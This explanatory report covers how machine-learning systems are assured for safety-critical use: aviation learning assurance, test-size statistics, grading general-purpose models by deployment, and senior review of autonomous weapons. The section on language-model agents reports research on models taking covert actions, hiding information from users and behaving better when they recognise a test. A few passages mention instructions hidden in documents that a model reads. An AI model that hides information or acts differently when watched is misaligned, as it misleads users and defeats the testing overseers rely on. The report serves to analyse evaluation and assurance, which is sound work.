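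To check whether the images cover the domain, engineers can divide each condition into ranges and count the images in every combination. Five conditions with four ranges each give 1,024 combinations (4⁵), but ten give more than a million, and the company will never have images for most of them. Some conditions, such as the landscape behind the other aircraft, don't divide into ranges at all. EASA's MLEAP research project concluded that engineers must assess coverage case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement. The evidence from this step therefore includes the experts' opinions as well as the counts, the label checks and a record of every change to the data.

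Before training, the developers record the type of model, the training method and the performance they expect. Afterwards they keep the training curves, which show how the error fell, and the results on the validation set. They also have to show that repeating the training gives a similar model. If it doesn't, good results may be partly due to luck.

They then verify the trained model on the test set. They add noise to the images, try snow and fog, include images from outside the domain, and search for inputs that might fool the model. The results go to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft.

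If the model fails, the developers may have to go back and improve the data or the training, and then they may need a new test set. Suppose a model that is slightly too unreliable has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers try 20 such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The second half of the W begins with moving the model to the aircraft's computer. Developers usually train a model on large machines, while the computer in a small aircraft has limited memory and power. Engineers fix the weights, remove the parts used only in training and convert the model to a format the aircraft's computer can run. They may also round the weights to save space. If such a change affects the model's behaviour, EASA requires developers to return to the training step and assess it there. The evidence from the conversion step is a list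 of the conversions, their effects and the tools used to make them.

Engineers verify the model again on the target computer. They run the test images through it and check that its outputs match the original model's within limits they set beforehand. They also measure its memory use and its slowest response, because a warning must arrive in time to prevent a collision. The records from these tests are close to those produced in conventional engineering.

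The W also includes an independent check of the data and the learning. For the camera system, a reviewer who didn't build the model might trace a sample of images from the camera to the final test and look for duplicates between the sets. The review creates a separate record of whether the developers followed their data requirements. Engineers then test the complete system against its original requirements in the usual way.

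### How many tests are enough

Suppose the company must show that its system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 aircraft. The rule of thumb of 3/p tests without a failure comes from the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters, (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when the miss rate p is right at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 1/10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 encounters. A single miss raises the number to about 47,000.

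The tests must be independent encounters, which are much harder to collect than images. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes. If those pictures come from only 100 encounters, and the system tends to see or miss an aircraft throughout an encounter, the company has closer to 100 tests. With no misses, that supports a miss rate below about 3%.

The encounters must also be representative. EASA defines this as sampling the data independently and "according to the right distribution", which means that conditions should be as common in the test as they will be in service. Suppose the system never misses an aircraft in clear air but misses 1 in 200 in haze, and only 1% of the test encounters are in haze:

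miss rate in the test's mix of weather: 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5 in 10,000
miss rate in a valley with haze 30% of the time: 0.30 × 0.005 = 15 in 10,000

The test contains 300 hazy encounters, so it has a 22% chance of showing no misses (0.995³⁰⁰). The company would then conclude that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. This is true for the weather in the test, but a pilot in the valley faces a miss rate 15 times that limit. A test ten times as large with the same share of haze would probably reveal some misses, but it still wouldn't measure the risk in the valley unless engineers analysed haze separately.

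The number of tests is the easy part to check. The company also has to know how often haze, low sun and unusual aircraft occur where its customers fly, and EASA acknowledges that reliable information on this is hard to get. Frequent configuration changes also make it harder to generalise from particular tests, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on testing.

In principle, developers could use theory to bound a model's errors on new data. EASA asks them for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model may do in service than in development. One classic version depends on the number of training examples N, the chance δ that the bound is wrong, and a measure of the model family's complexity, d, called its VC dimension:

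gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Suppose d is one million, δ is 5%, and the company has 100 million training images. The gap could then be as large as 23 percentage points. To guarantee a gap below one point, the company would need about 124 billion images. EASA therefore accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests bounds based on a large test set instead. Both methods assume that the examples are representative.

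### Authority and criticality in EASA's scheme

EASA grades an AI system by how it shares work with its user. This table gives the four levels as EASA (2026) presented them to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, with versions of the camera system as illustrations:

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: Non-decisional automation | The system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | It counts passing aircraft for a traffic survey |
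| 1: Assistance | The user decides, with the system's help, and takes every action | It warns the pilot or suggests a turn |
| 2: Human-AI teaming | The system can choose and carry out actions, but the user oversees it and can override it at any time | It turns the aircraft while the pilot watches |
| 3: Advanced automation | The system acts with a person monitoring remotely, or with nobody involved | It steers a drone away from traffic |

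Like most scales for AI agents, these levels describe the user's role without establishing whether the user can perform it. For example, a pilot can't override a turn that happens too fast to notice. EASA does ask whether the human role is realistic, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

The second grade is the assurance level, which aviation already uses for conventional software. Engineers set it according to what could happen if the function fails. The levels run from A to E and correspond roughly to catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effects.

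The defence table combines authority and severity into one index, while EASA uses them separately to select and adjust a long list of objectives. Every developer must analyse the system's safety, security and ethics in full. The objectives for learning assurance, human factors and risk mitigation vary with the two grades. For example, a highly critical system needs a test set that shares no data with the training and validation sets, but a less critical one may be allowed some overlap. As the AI level rises, the developer must do more to keep users from losing their skills, and the expectations are stricter where the user and the system collaborate closely.

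This is a working autonomy-graded scheme for learned systems, but in 2024 it did not cover the most dangerous functions. EASA said it would initially accept learned parts in aircraft only at level C or below, or at level D or below for models trained on unlabelled data. The concept paper had no guidance for Level 3. EASA cited limited experience and said developers didn't yet have acceptable ways to meet some objectives at the highest levels. The network in the Navy's delivery robot would far exceed the limit.

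That limit is hard to remove because testing would take too long. Aviation regulators generally expect catastrophic failures on a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To support that rate by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They couldn't test conventional software for that long either, but there they can also rely on analysis of the design and code.

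In conventional practice, engineers can sometimes develop a part to a lower assurance level because an independent part backs it up. For now, EASA doesn't allow that reduction inside the learned part of a system. The restriction is sensible because separately built models often make the same mistakes, but it means that adding a second network doesn't reduce the work the way a second safeguard can in the defence scheme.

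### The rules so far

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. However, EASA was already applying its early AI papers to certification projects in 2023 through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for binding rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wants a framework that it can later extend to other parts of aviation.

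The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them, so it stops at Level 2. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March, but by September EASA had yet to publish either its responses or the second proposal.

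Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge.

Industry is writing its own standard, which engineers could use to show that they meet the regulators' requirements. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on it since 2019. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, describes a draft that covers only models trained on labelled data and fixed before use. The objectives and the evidence depend on how a failure would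 affect safety, and level C is the highest the draft allows in aircraft.

For air traffic systems, the draft covers a software assurance level (SWAL 2) that EASA excluded in 2024. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, so a company couldn't use it to show that pilots will notice a false warning or that an attacker can't tamper with the images.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

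### Fixed models, learning models and safety arguments

Like EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that training breaks the links engineers normally trace between a system's requirements and its details. The roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which continues to change. Engineers can assess learned AI before use, monitor it, and assess each new version. They can't approve every version of learning AI, so they would have to show that the learning process itself remains safe, perhaps with constant monitoring or repeated certification.

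The FAA treats AI that keeps learning in service as a research topic that may need new regulations, and EASA won't accept it for now. The reason is that further learning makes test results out of date. If the camera system passes 30,000 encounters and then adjusts its weights after every flight, the results no longer describe the model in use.

The distinction is less clear for AI agents that keep notes for later tasks while their weights stay fixed. The FAA's test is whether the algorithm adapts in its operating environment, which suggests that such an agent should count as learning AI. An owner who wants the simpler route could erase the notes after each task or have someone approve them as an update.

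The FAA is less prescriptive than EASA about the evidence. It wants companies to gain experience with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have minor effects, and to work out methods project by project. It also objects to describing AI in human terms, such as calling it a copilot, because a pilot might then expect it to fail in the ways a person does. EASA uses such language when it refers to "human-AI teaming", though the two agencies largely agree about where to begin.

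University of York researchers published a third approach, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in 2021. Its six stages are setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. These resemble the steps of the W, but each stage also produces part of a written safety argument. For the camera system, one claim might be that the model detects gliders in low sun. The developer would have to connect that claim to the requirement behind it, the images and the test results, and explain why that evidence is sufficient.

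AMLAS can help developers notice when their evidence doesn't fit together, as when the test images come from a different camera. They could miss this while completing a list of objectives. AMLAS also applies outside aviation, but it doesn't set the amount of evidence by autonomy level, so a regulator would need to combine it with a grading scheme such as EASA's.

### Results from applied cases

Daedalean took its traffic detector through the steps of the W on paper. Its chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, told Avionics International that the company had "at least enough to file a real application". That suggests developers can follow the process for a real product, though filing an application is still far from getting approval.

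There is a more concrete result for one step, verifying the trained model, from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Like the other systems in its family, ACAS Xu chooses advice by comparing the risks of possible manoeuvres. The original design stored the scores for these manoeuvres in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained a set of small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

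In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked 45 of these networks with Reluplex, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within the ranges of distance and speed they specified. Each proof covers every input in those ranges, which testing inputs one by one could not do.

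Reluplex also found an error in one of the networks. If the other aircraft was far above or below and the network had just advised a gentle left turn, it was supposed to repeat that advice or report no conflict, but for at least one input it did neither.

The method worked because each network had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and because engineers could write the correct behaviour in terms of those inputs. They could also compare the networks with the original table. A network that reads camera images can have millions of inputs, and nobody can write a formula that identifies the images showing a glider. EASA calls such proofs promising but finds they appear limited to small regions around particular inputs. An engineer could prove that slight noise doesn't change the model's answer for one picture of a glider, but this would provide little assurance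 about its answer for a different glider.

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians. They published a complete safety case, but only for a deliberately minimal operating domain in a simulator. Their work, like ACAS Xu, suggests that the evidence becomes convincing when developers keep the task small.

### What learning assurance can replace

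For the camera system, learning assurance can reasonably replace much of the conventional work. The company can list the main conditions, label the right answers and count the misses. Reviewers can examine the images in place of the detailed requirements that nobody could write. This produces a measured failure rate for a stated domain, which MIL-STD-882E never provides for software.

But tests of a trained model only support conclusions about how often it does something under conditions like those in the test, whereas engineers can rule out an action on every flight by reading a conventional program.

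EASA acknowledges this with a separate set of objectives for the risk that remains when engineers can't fully explain a model. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on three years of American research, considers reducing that risk through run-time assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the learned system and takes over if it leaves safe limits. The report still concludes that assurance and certification must advance significantly before safety-critical aviation systems can use AI safely.

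### Language-model agents

Airlines are already looking at systems that fit the W much less well. At an EASA event, the Lufthansa Group described investigating a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. Suppose another airline turns a similar assistant into an agent that reads a mechanic's description of a fault, searches the manuals, orders parts and books the repair.

The airline can't list the agent's inputs as it could list altitudes and weather. A mechanic may describe the same fault in countless ways, attach a photograph or mention halfway through that another part is missing. The agent also changes its own inputs, because the result of one search determines what it reads next, so a job that takes 40 steps doesn't provide 40 independent tests. Engineers can treat each whole job as one test, but then they need 30,000 jobs to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000,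 and someone has to judge whether each repair plan was right.

The data requirements are also a problem. EASA expects a developer to trace data from its source to its final use, but the airline bought the language model from a company that trained it on an enormous amount of text. The concept paper lets a developer start the trace at a later point if the developer explains how the supplier managed the data before then. The airline would need the supplier's cooperation to do this, and even a full list of the text wouldn't show which documents caused a bad behavior in the model. The supplier also trained the model without knowing that an airline would use it for repairs.

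The most serious difficulty is that a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An image classifier can also do better on test images than in service, but usually because the images differ in a way engineers could find, such as the amount of haze. A language model can detect that the situation itself is artificial, for instance from a customer called "Test User" or a temptation that is too obvious. Being tested is then one of the conditions that affect its behaviour, and that condition is present in every encounter in the test set.

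Schoen and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025, when they studied OpenAI models that sometimes took covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Special training cut the rate of covert actions for one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and experiments that varied the amount of this reasoning showed that more of it led to fewer covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

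Suppose the maintenance agent passes all 30,000 tests but recognised 90% of them and was on its best behaviour. Only the other 3,000 say anything about how it behaves when it thinks the job is real:

if all 30,000 tests count: failure rate below 3/30,000 = 1 in 10,000
if only 3,000 count: failure rate below 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

If the agent recognised every test, the results don't support any limit. The airline can't tell from the pass rate which case applies, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. A model's written output doesn't always show whether it recognised a test.

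### Replies in defence of learning assurance

Defenders can reply that the airline has defined the task too broadly. It could restrict the agent to one type of aircraft, a fixed set of manuals and a form with set fields for the fault. A conventional program could reject any part number that isn't approved for that aircraft. The remaining task is much closer to a perception problem, with a domain that engineers can describe and answers they can check. This is good advice, but each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive, and an airline whose form allows only ten faults and ten repairs may not need one.

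They can also say that someone can check the agent's output. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify what it produces. A mechanic would meet that condition by working out the repair from the manual before looking at the agent's plan. The experiments with doctors suggest that many people would instead read the plan, find it plausible and sign, which wouldn't be independent verification.

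A better way to deal with test recognition is to test the agent on real work. The airline could run the agent on each day's actual faults without placing its orders, and compare its plans with what the mechanics did. Real faults contain no clues that a tester invented. The agent might still notice that its orders never lead to deliveries. The airline could simulate the deliveries to hide this, but the simulation may also contain clues. And if the agent's plan differs from the mechanics' repair, the airline won't learn how the agent's repair would have gone.

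Monitoring in service avoids both problems because the agent's work has real consequences. The FAA and EASA both expect developers to keep collecting evidence after approval. If the airline lets the agent handle only harmless faults at first, its mistakes will do little harm while the count of successful jobs grows. But harmless faults aren't representative of dangerous ones, so the airline would have to restart the count each time it gave the agent more serious work.

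An airline with 500 suitable faults a day would need 60 days to reach 30,000 jobs, even if all the jobs were independent and the agent made no mistakes. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the evidence will be out of date by the time it is complete. Under the FAA's rule for learned AI, each new version needs its own assurance, so the airline would have to keep the old model until it had tested the new one, or find a way to show that some of the old results still apply.

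## Grading general-purpose models that have no fixed role

The defence scheme grades a function inside a known system against a list of known hazards. A general-purpose model such as the airline's comes without a defined system or hazard list, so engineers can't assign it a control category until someone decides what it will do.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose a chemical plant uses one language model in three places. It summarises maintenance reports for the planners who schedule routine repairs. In the control room, it reads the alarms and suggests what the operator should do. On one reactor, it adjusts the valve that lets in cooling water, and too little cooling could make the reactor explode. Engineers might grade the three roles like this:

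| Role | Worst credible mishap | What could stop an error | Control category | Severity | Criticality index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise reports | Planners put off a repair and a pump breaks, at a cost of $300,000 | The planners' own inspections | 4 | Marginal | 4 |
| Advise the operator | The operator cuts the cooling and the reactor explodes | The operator's own instruments, and a separate automatic shutdown | 4 | Catastrophic | 3 |
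| Adjust the valve | The reactor overheats and explodes | The automatic shutdown, which has time to act | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |

The model's weights are identical in every row, but the plant needs only safety-specific tests for the summaries, while it has to analyse everything down to the code for the valve. A single index for the model would be wrong for at least two of the three jobs.

The grades also depend on details that only people at the plant know. If planners start using the summaries to decide when to inspect the automatic shutdown, an omission could leave the shutdown broken when the reactor overheats, so the severity becomes catastrophic and the index becomes 3. If the operator has one minute to respond and no other display shows the fault, the advice moves to category 2 and its index becomes 1.

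### Parts made for an unknown user

Engineers already use many components whose makers didn't know how they would be used. The Department of Defense counts commercial and reused programs as software, so a bought program needs an index for its new job just as new code does. It is harder to find evidence that matches the index. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) describes this problem with commercial computer chips in aircraft. Aircraft suppliers can't count a chipmaker's design process as evidence, because the chipmaker never considered the needs of aircraft.

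Under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, a supplier can develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the supplier develops the part for an assumed context instead of a particular vehicle. For example, a company that makes brake pedal sensors might assume that the car supplies between 4.5 and 5.5 volts, and that the car's computer switches to a backup if the signal stops. The company promises that the sensor will report the pedal's position to within 1% under those conditions. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the real car. The supplier is also supposed to verify every possible configuration of the part, or argue why it need not.

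Assessing a part that has no fixed role is difficult even when the part is fairly simple. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor for cars that one of them advised on. One car might have a motor at each front wheel and another on the rear axle, while a second car might have motors only at the back. McDermid et al. found that covering all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design.

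### What a language model's assumptions would say

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want AI models to come with similar assumptions of use, and with obligations for whoever builds them into a product. For the chemical plant, the developer's list might include these:

| Assumption | How the plant could check it |
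| --- | --- |
| The model's version stays fixed | Get a fixed version from the supplier and confirm it at every start |
| A conventional program rejects unsafe valve settings | Read the program and test it |
| A competent person checks the advice before acting on it | Insert false advice during drills and count how often operators catch it |
| Nobody can hide instructions in the text that the model reads | Trace where each document comes from, though a contractor's report could still contain some |
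| The plant's questions resemble those in the developer's tests | No reliable method |

The last assumption matters most because the developer's test results depend on it. A carmaker can measure whether the supply is at 5.2 volts, but the plant has no way to measure whether an alarm caused by two leaking valves and a faulty gauge resembles anything the developer tested.

Verifying every configuration is also out of the question. Customers configure a language model partly by writing instructions for it. If the instructions are 100 words long and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the number of possible configurations is:

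10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Nearly all of these are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The developer would have to argue that a small sample is enough, even though changing the wording can change what a model does.

The developer's promise would also be weaker than the sensor company's. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the statistical basis of language models can't support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs, and that suppliers along the chain depend on precise specifications. A developer could report that the model answered 99% of a set of test questions correctly, but couldn't promise that the model will never suggest closing the cooling valve during an emergency. This is a serious objection to letting the model control the valve, but a much weaker objection to letting it write summaries.

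### Grading each deployment

One answer is to grade each use of a model instead of the model itself. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) recommends a separate risk assessment for every intended use, starting from MIL-STD-882E. Khlaaf also led the work on the severity scale for Codex, and admits that the earlier framework left it unclear how to assess a model with many applications.

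Khlaaf's remedy is to define an operating domain first, as developers of self-driving cars do. For AI, the definition would cover the application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves, whom errors could harm, and the assets at stake. For the control room, it might specify one reactor, trained operators, a fixed list of alarms, and a screen with no connection to the valves. The engineers then look for hazards within those limits.

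This approach produces grades like those in the plant's table, and the analysis is done by people who know the reactor. But it repeats a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 plants use the model and each assessment takes 20 days, including 12 spent learning how the model behaves in general. Together the plants would spend 12,000 days, or about 50 years of one person's work, on much the same questions. A small plant might not have anyone qualified to do the assessment. And since each assessment covers a single site, nobody grades the harm from a fault that appears at all 1,000 plants at once.

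### Grading for the worst role

The developer could instead grade the model, before release, for the most dangerous job anyone might credibly give it. AI companies do something similar when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. McDermid and colleagues describe another version, the "inability" argument that a model can't cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. If that is true, the developer doesn't need to know how customers will use the model.

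This works best for misuse, where the harm depends little on which company installed the model. For accidents, it gives nearly every model an index of 1, because someone could connect almost any language model to a reactor valve. A plant would have to do index 1 work even on a model that only writes maintenance summaries. Engineers can't complete that work on a neural network, so a top official would have to accept the risk. Officials who had to sign for every summarising tool would soon sign without reading.

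The inability argument also gets harder to make as models improve. McDermid and colleagues doubt that it can be strong without a much fuller understanding of the models. They are even more sceptical of "deference", in which developers rely on an AI adviser to judge whether another model is safe. The adviser could share the other model's faults unless it is a different model with different training data.

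### Splitting the evidence

The third possibility is for the developer to supply evidence about the model and the deployer to supply evidence about its use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structure for this. One argument covers the general-purpose model, including its risky capabilities and the tests of its safeguards. Another covers any version trained for a specific purpose. Both support an argument about the whole system, including its hazards, backups and operators. That argument supports an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. At the chemical plant, the developer would write the argument about the general model, and the plant and its software vendor would write the rest.

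*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes joining such parts with contracts that state what each component assumes and guarantees. When a developer replaces the model, engineers would redo only the affected contracts. That would help the airline whose supplier changes its model every two months, but the airline would first have to test each new model to find out which contracts it affects.

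Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that the developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide one. In their 12-week exercise, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team started from the nearest substitute, a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them from people.

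The team doubted that the case was relevant to RobotCorp and found objections it couldn't answer. It narrowed the plan from general use to a coding agent for the product developers, and added controls of its own. It still didn't decide to deploy the agent, and instead considered whether RobotCorp should pay for more controls and evidence. This was one exercise with an invented company, and a safety case written for customers might have served it better.

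### Who can find the hazards

Neither the developer nor the plant's staff can do the whole hazard analysis alone. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what changed in the latest version, but it can't list the equipment that customers will connect. The plant's staff know how fast their reactor overheats and who is on shift at night, but they can't see the training data.

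McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to combine what they know. The developer would report the general ways in which the model goes wrong. The deployer would then work out what each could do on site, using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method in which engineers go through a list of guidewords to imagine how something could depart from its intended function. Suppose the developer reports that the model sometimes makes up a value that is missing from a table. For the control-room adviser, the guidewords might lead to these hazards:

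- Omission: a temperature gauge fails, the model fills in a normal reading, and the operator gets no warning.
- Commission: the model fills in a high reading and tells the operator to shut down a healthy reactor.
- Too much: the model makes up a low flow rate and suggests opening a valve much too far.
- Other than: a valve number is missing from the log, and the model names the wrong valve.

The plant could deal with the first hazard by having a conventional program check that every gauge is working before the model receives any data. Without the developer's report, the plant might not have thought to look for made-up readings. McDermid and colleagues call their idea speculative, and it can cover only failures that somebody has already found. Plants would therefore need to report incidents to the developer, which may notice a pattern across hundreds of sites that no single plant could see.

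Some hazards go unnoticed unless someone has information from both the model's developer and the plant that uses it. The plant might buy its adviser from one vendor and a program that checks the advice from another, without knowing that both vendors used the same model. The developer knows that it has two customers, but not that their products protect the same reactor. The plant could require its vendors to name the models they use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, partly so that a reviewer can check whether the manufacturer considered the real conditions of use and whether the supplier considered how its component fits into the manufacturer's system. If the developer won't show its part of the assurance case to customers, an independent assessor could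 read the whole case under a confidentiality agreement.

### Khlaaf's case against general assurance

Khlaaf thinks a developer can show that a general-purpose model is safe only for a particular use. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm its surroundings, so engineers have to know what those are. A general-purpose model has no operating domain, and Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk "intractable" because it has so many possible applications. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

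*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) applies the argument to military AI. It argues that general benchmarks can't establish whether a model is fit to help select targets, because they don't test that job. It cites reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages when identifying targets in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were less accurate in Arabic.

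They also want society to set a limit on acceptable risk before anyone argues that a system meets it, and they object to AI companies setting that limit. Their example of a proper limit is the Safety Integrity Level. A protective function at level 1 may fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to work, and one at level 4 only 0.001% to 0.01%. To support a rate below 0.01%, engineers would need the same 30,000 failure-free tests as for the aircraft camera, and a high score on a general exam would not replace any of those tests.

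A deployer can supply the missing domain itself. The plant could give the model only four sensor readings and let it choose among five valve settings. Khlaaf's argument allows for this, since it is directed at claims about models in general. But the model would still be a general-purpose one, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that training a model for general tasks adds ways for it to fail. For example, a language model that reads maintenance reports as well as sensor readings might follow an instruction hidden in a report, which a controller trained only on sensor readings can't do.

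The York researchers reply that evidence about the general model can be one part of a larger argument. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that the BIG argument sets no concrete limits on risk and leaves the question of acceptable risk to "AI advisors". The first complaint is fair, although a structure meant for every industry could hardly set one limit for all of them. The second seems misplaced, because Habli and colleagues say that affected people or their representatives, such as regulators, should be the ones to accept the trade-offs.

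Some dangers also come from the model itself, wherever people use it. McDermid and colleagues liken the theft of a model's weights to the far-reaching risks that aircraft engineers analyse separately, such as an engine bursting and severing power, fuel and hydraulic lines. A plant's hazard list would not include criminals using a stolen copy of the model elsewhere. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful for questions of misuse, but warn against mistaking them for a safety assessment.

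Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a reply to the objection that plants trust human operators, who are general-purpose too, after training them for one job. An operator who passes a written exam on reactors can almost certainly read a gauge, but a model that passes the same exam may not be able to.

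The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) finds that assurance practices for human-written software also apply to software with AI in it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Khlaaf, because the same chapter says that an auditor can't judge whether a model is safe by reading it, and recommends that the Pentagon sponsor a further study. Khlaaf's argument is a strong objection to calling a model safe for critical work in general. It doesn't justify developers withholding what they know about how their models fail, because deployers need that information for the assessment Khlaaf recommends.

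### NASA's guidance

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software engineering handbook, covers general-purpose models and AI agents. It recommends that, until agency policy changes, projects use AI only where it isn't safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented AI safety case and risk controls.

The safety case should list hazards, such as made-up answers and unsafe tool use, along with the protections, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. For agents, NASA also expects limits on their authority and human approval before certain actions. It tells projects to measure whether oversight works, for example by how often people override the AI. If the chemical plant followed this guidance, it could use the summaries without special approval but would need an approved safety case for the valve. The requirements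 for the advice to operators would depend on whether the plant's managers classified it as safety-critical, and managers in a hurry would have a reason to avoid that classification.

The handbook doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. One passage says that nobody yet has a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles. Another lets a project use AI as safety-critical code if the project vets its plan for development, training and testing, and can explain why it needs AI and whether anything else checks the AI's actions. These passages are compatible only if the approving authority may accept less than proof.

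In effect, NASA grades each deployment and also expects the project to produce the evidence about the model. Projects should document the source and licensing of every dataset and be able to recreate the model. Unlike a team that trained its own image classifier, a team that rents a language model needs the developer's help to do either. It can still record its own instructions, documents and test results, and keep the previous version of the model ready in case the new one does worse.

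## Senior review of autonomous weapons under DoD Directive 3000.09

NASA recommends that projects use AI in safety-critical roles only if the appropriate authority has approved it. DoD Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets a more demanding rule for certain autonomous weapons. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before full development begins, and three must approve it again before troops can use it, even if it has passed every test. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also directs developers to follow MIL-STD-882E for software safety, so one weapon can be subject to both that standard and senior review.

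### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

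The directive therefore classifies a missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by a sailor as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back, and a gun that picks out incoming missiles by itself as autonomous, even if a sailor can stop it at any moment.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group of targets, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected. The answer affects whether the drones count as autonomous weapons, and only autonomous weapons can require senior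 review.

The label also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but has been used with an operator who makes the final decision to attack. Such a weapon can avoid senior review as long as the military does not intend it to select its own targets in any mode. Commanders need approval before using it that way, but this is only a written rule, and a commander under attack might be able to break it by changing a setting.

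### Which weapons need review

A flow chart in the directive takes a programme through four questions. The examples here are illustrations.

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will it work only as a semi-autonomous one? A missile that attacks the ship its operator chose would qualify.
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment, and defends a base or vehicle with people in it against a sudden or overwhelming attack? A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would qualify.
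3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment, and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels? A gun that protects an uncrewed supply boat from drones would qualify.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link would qualify.

A programme needs senior review if the answer to all four questions is no; otherwise it follows the ordinary rules for buying weapons.

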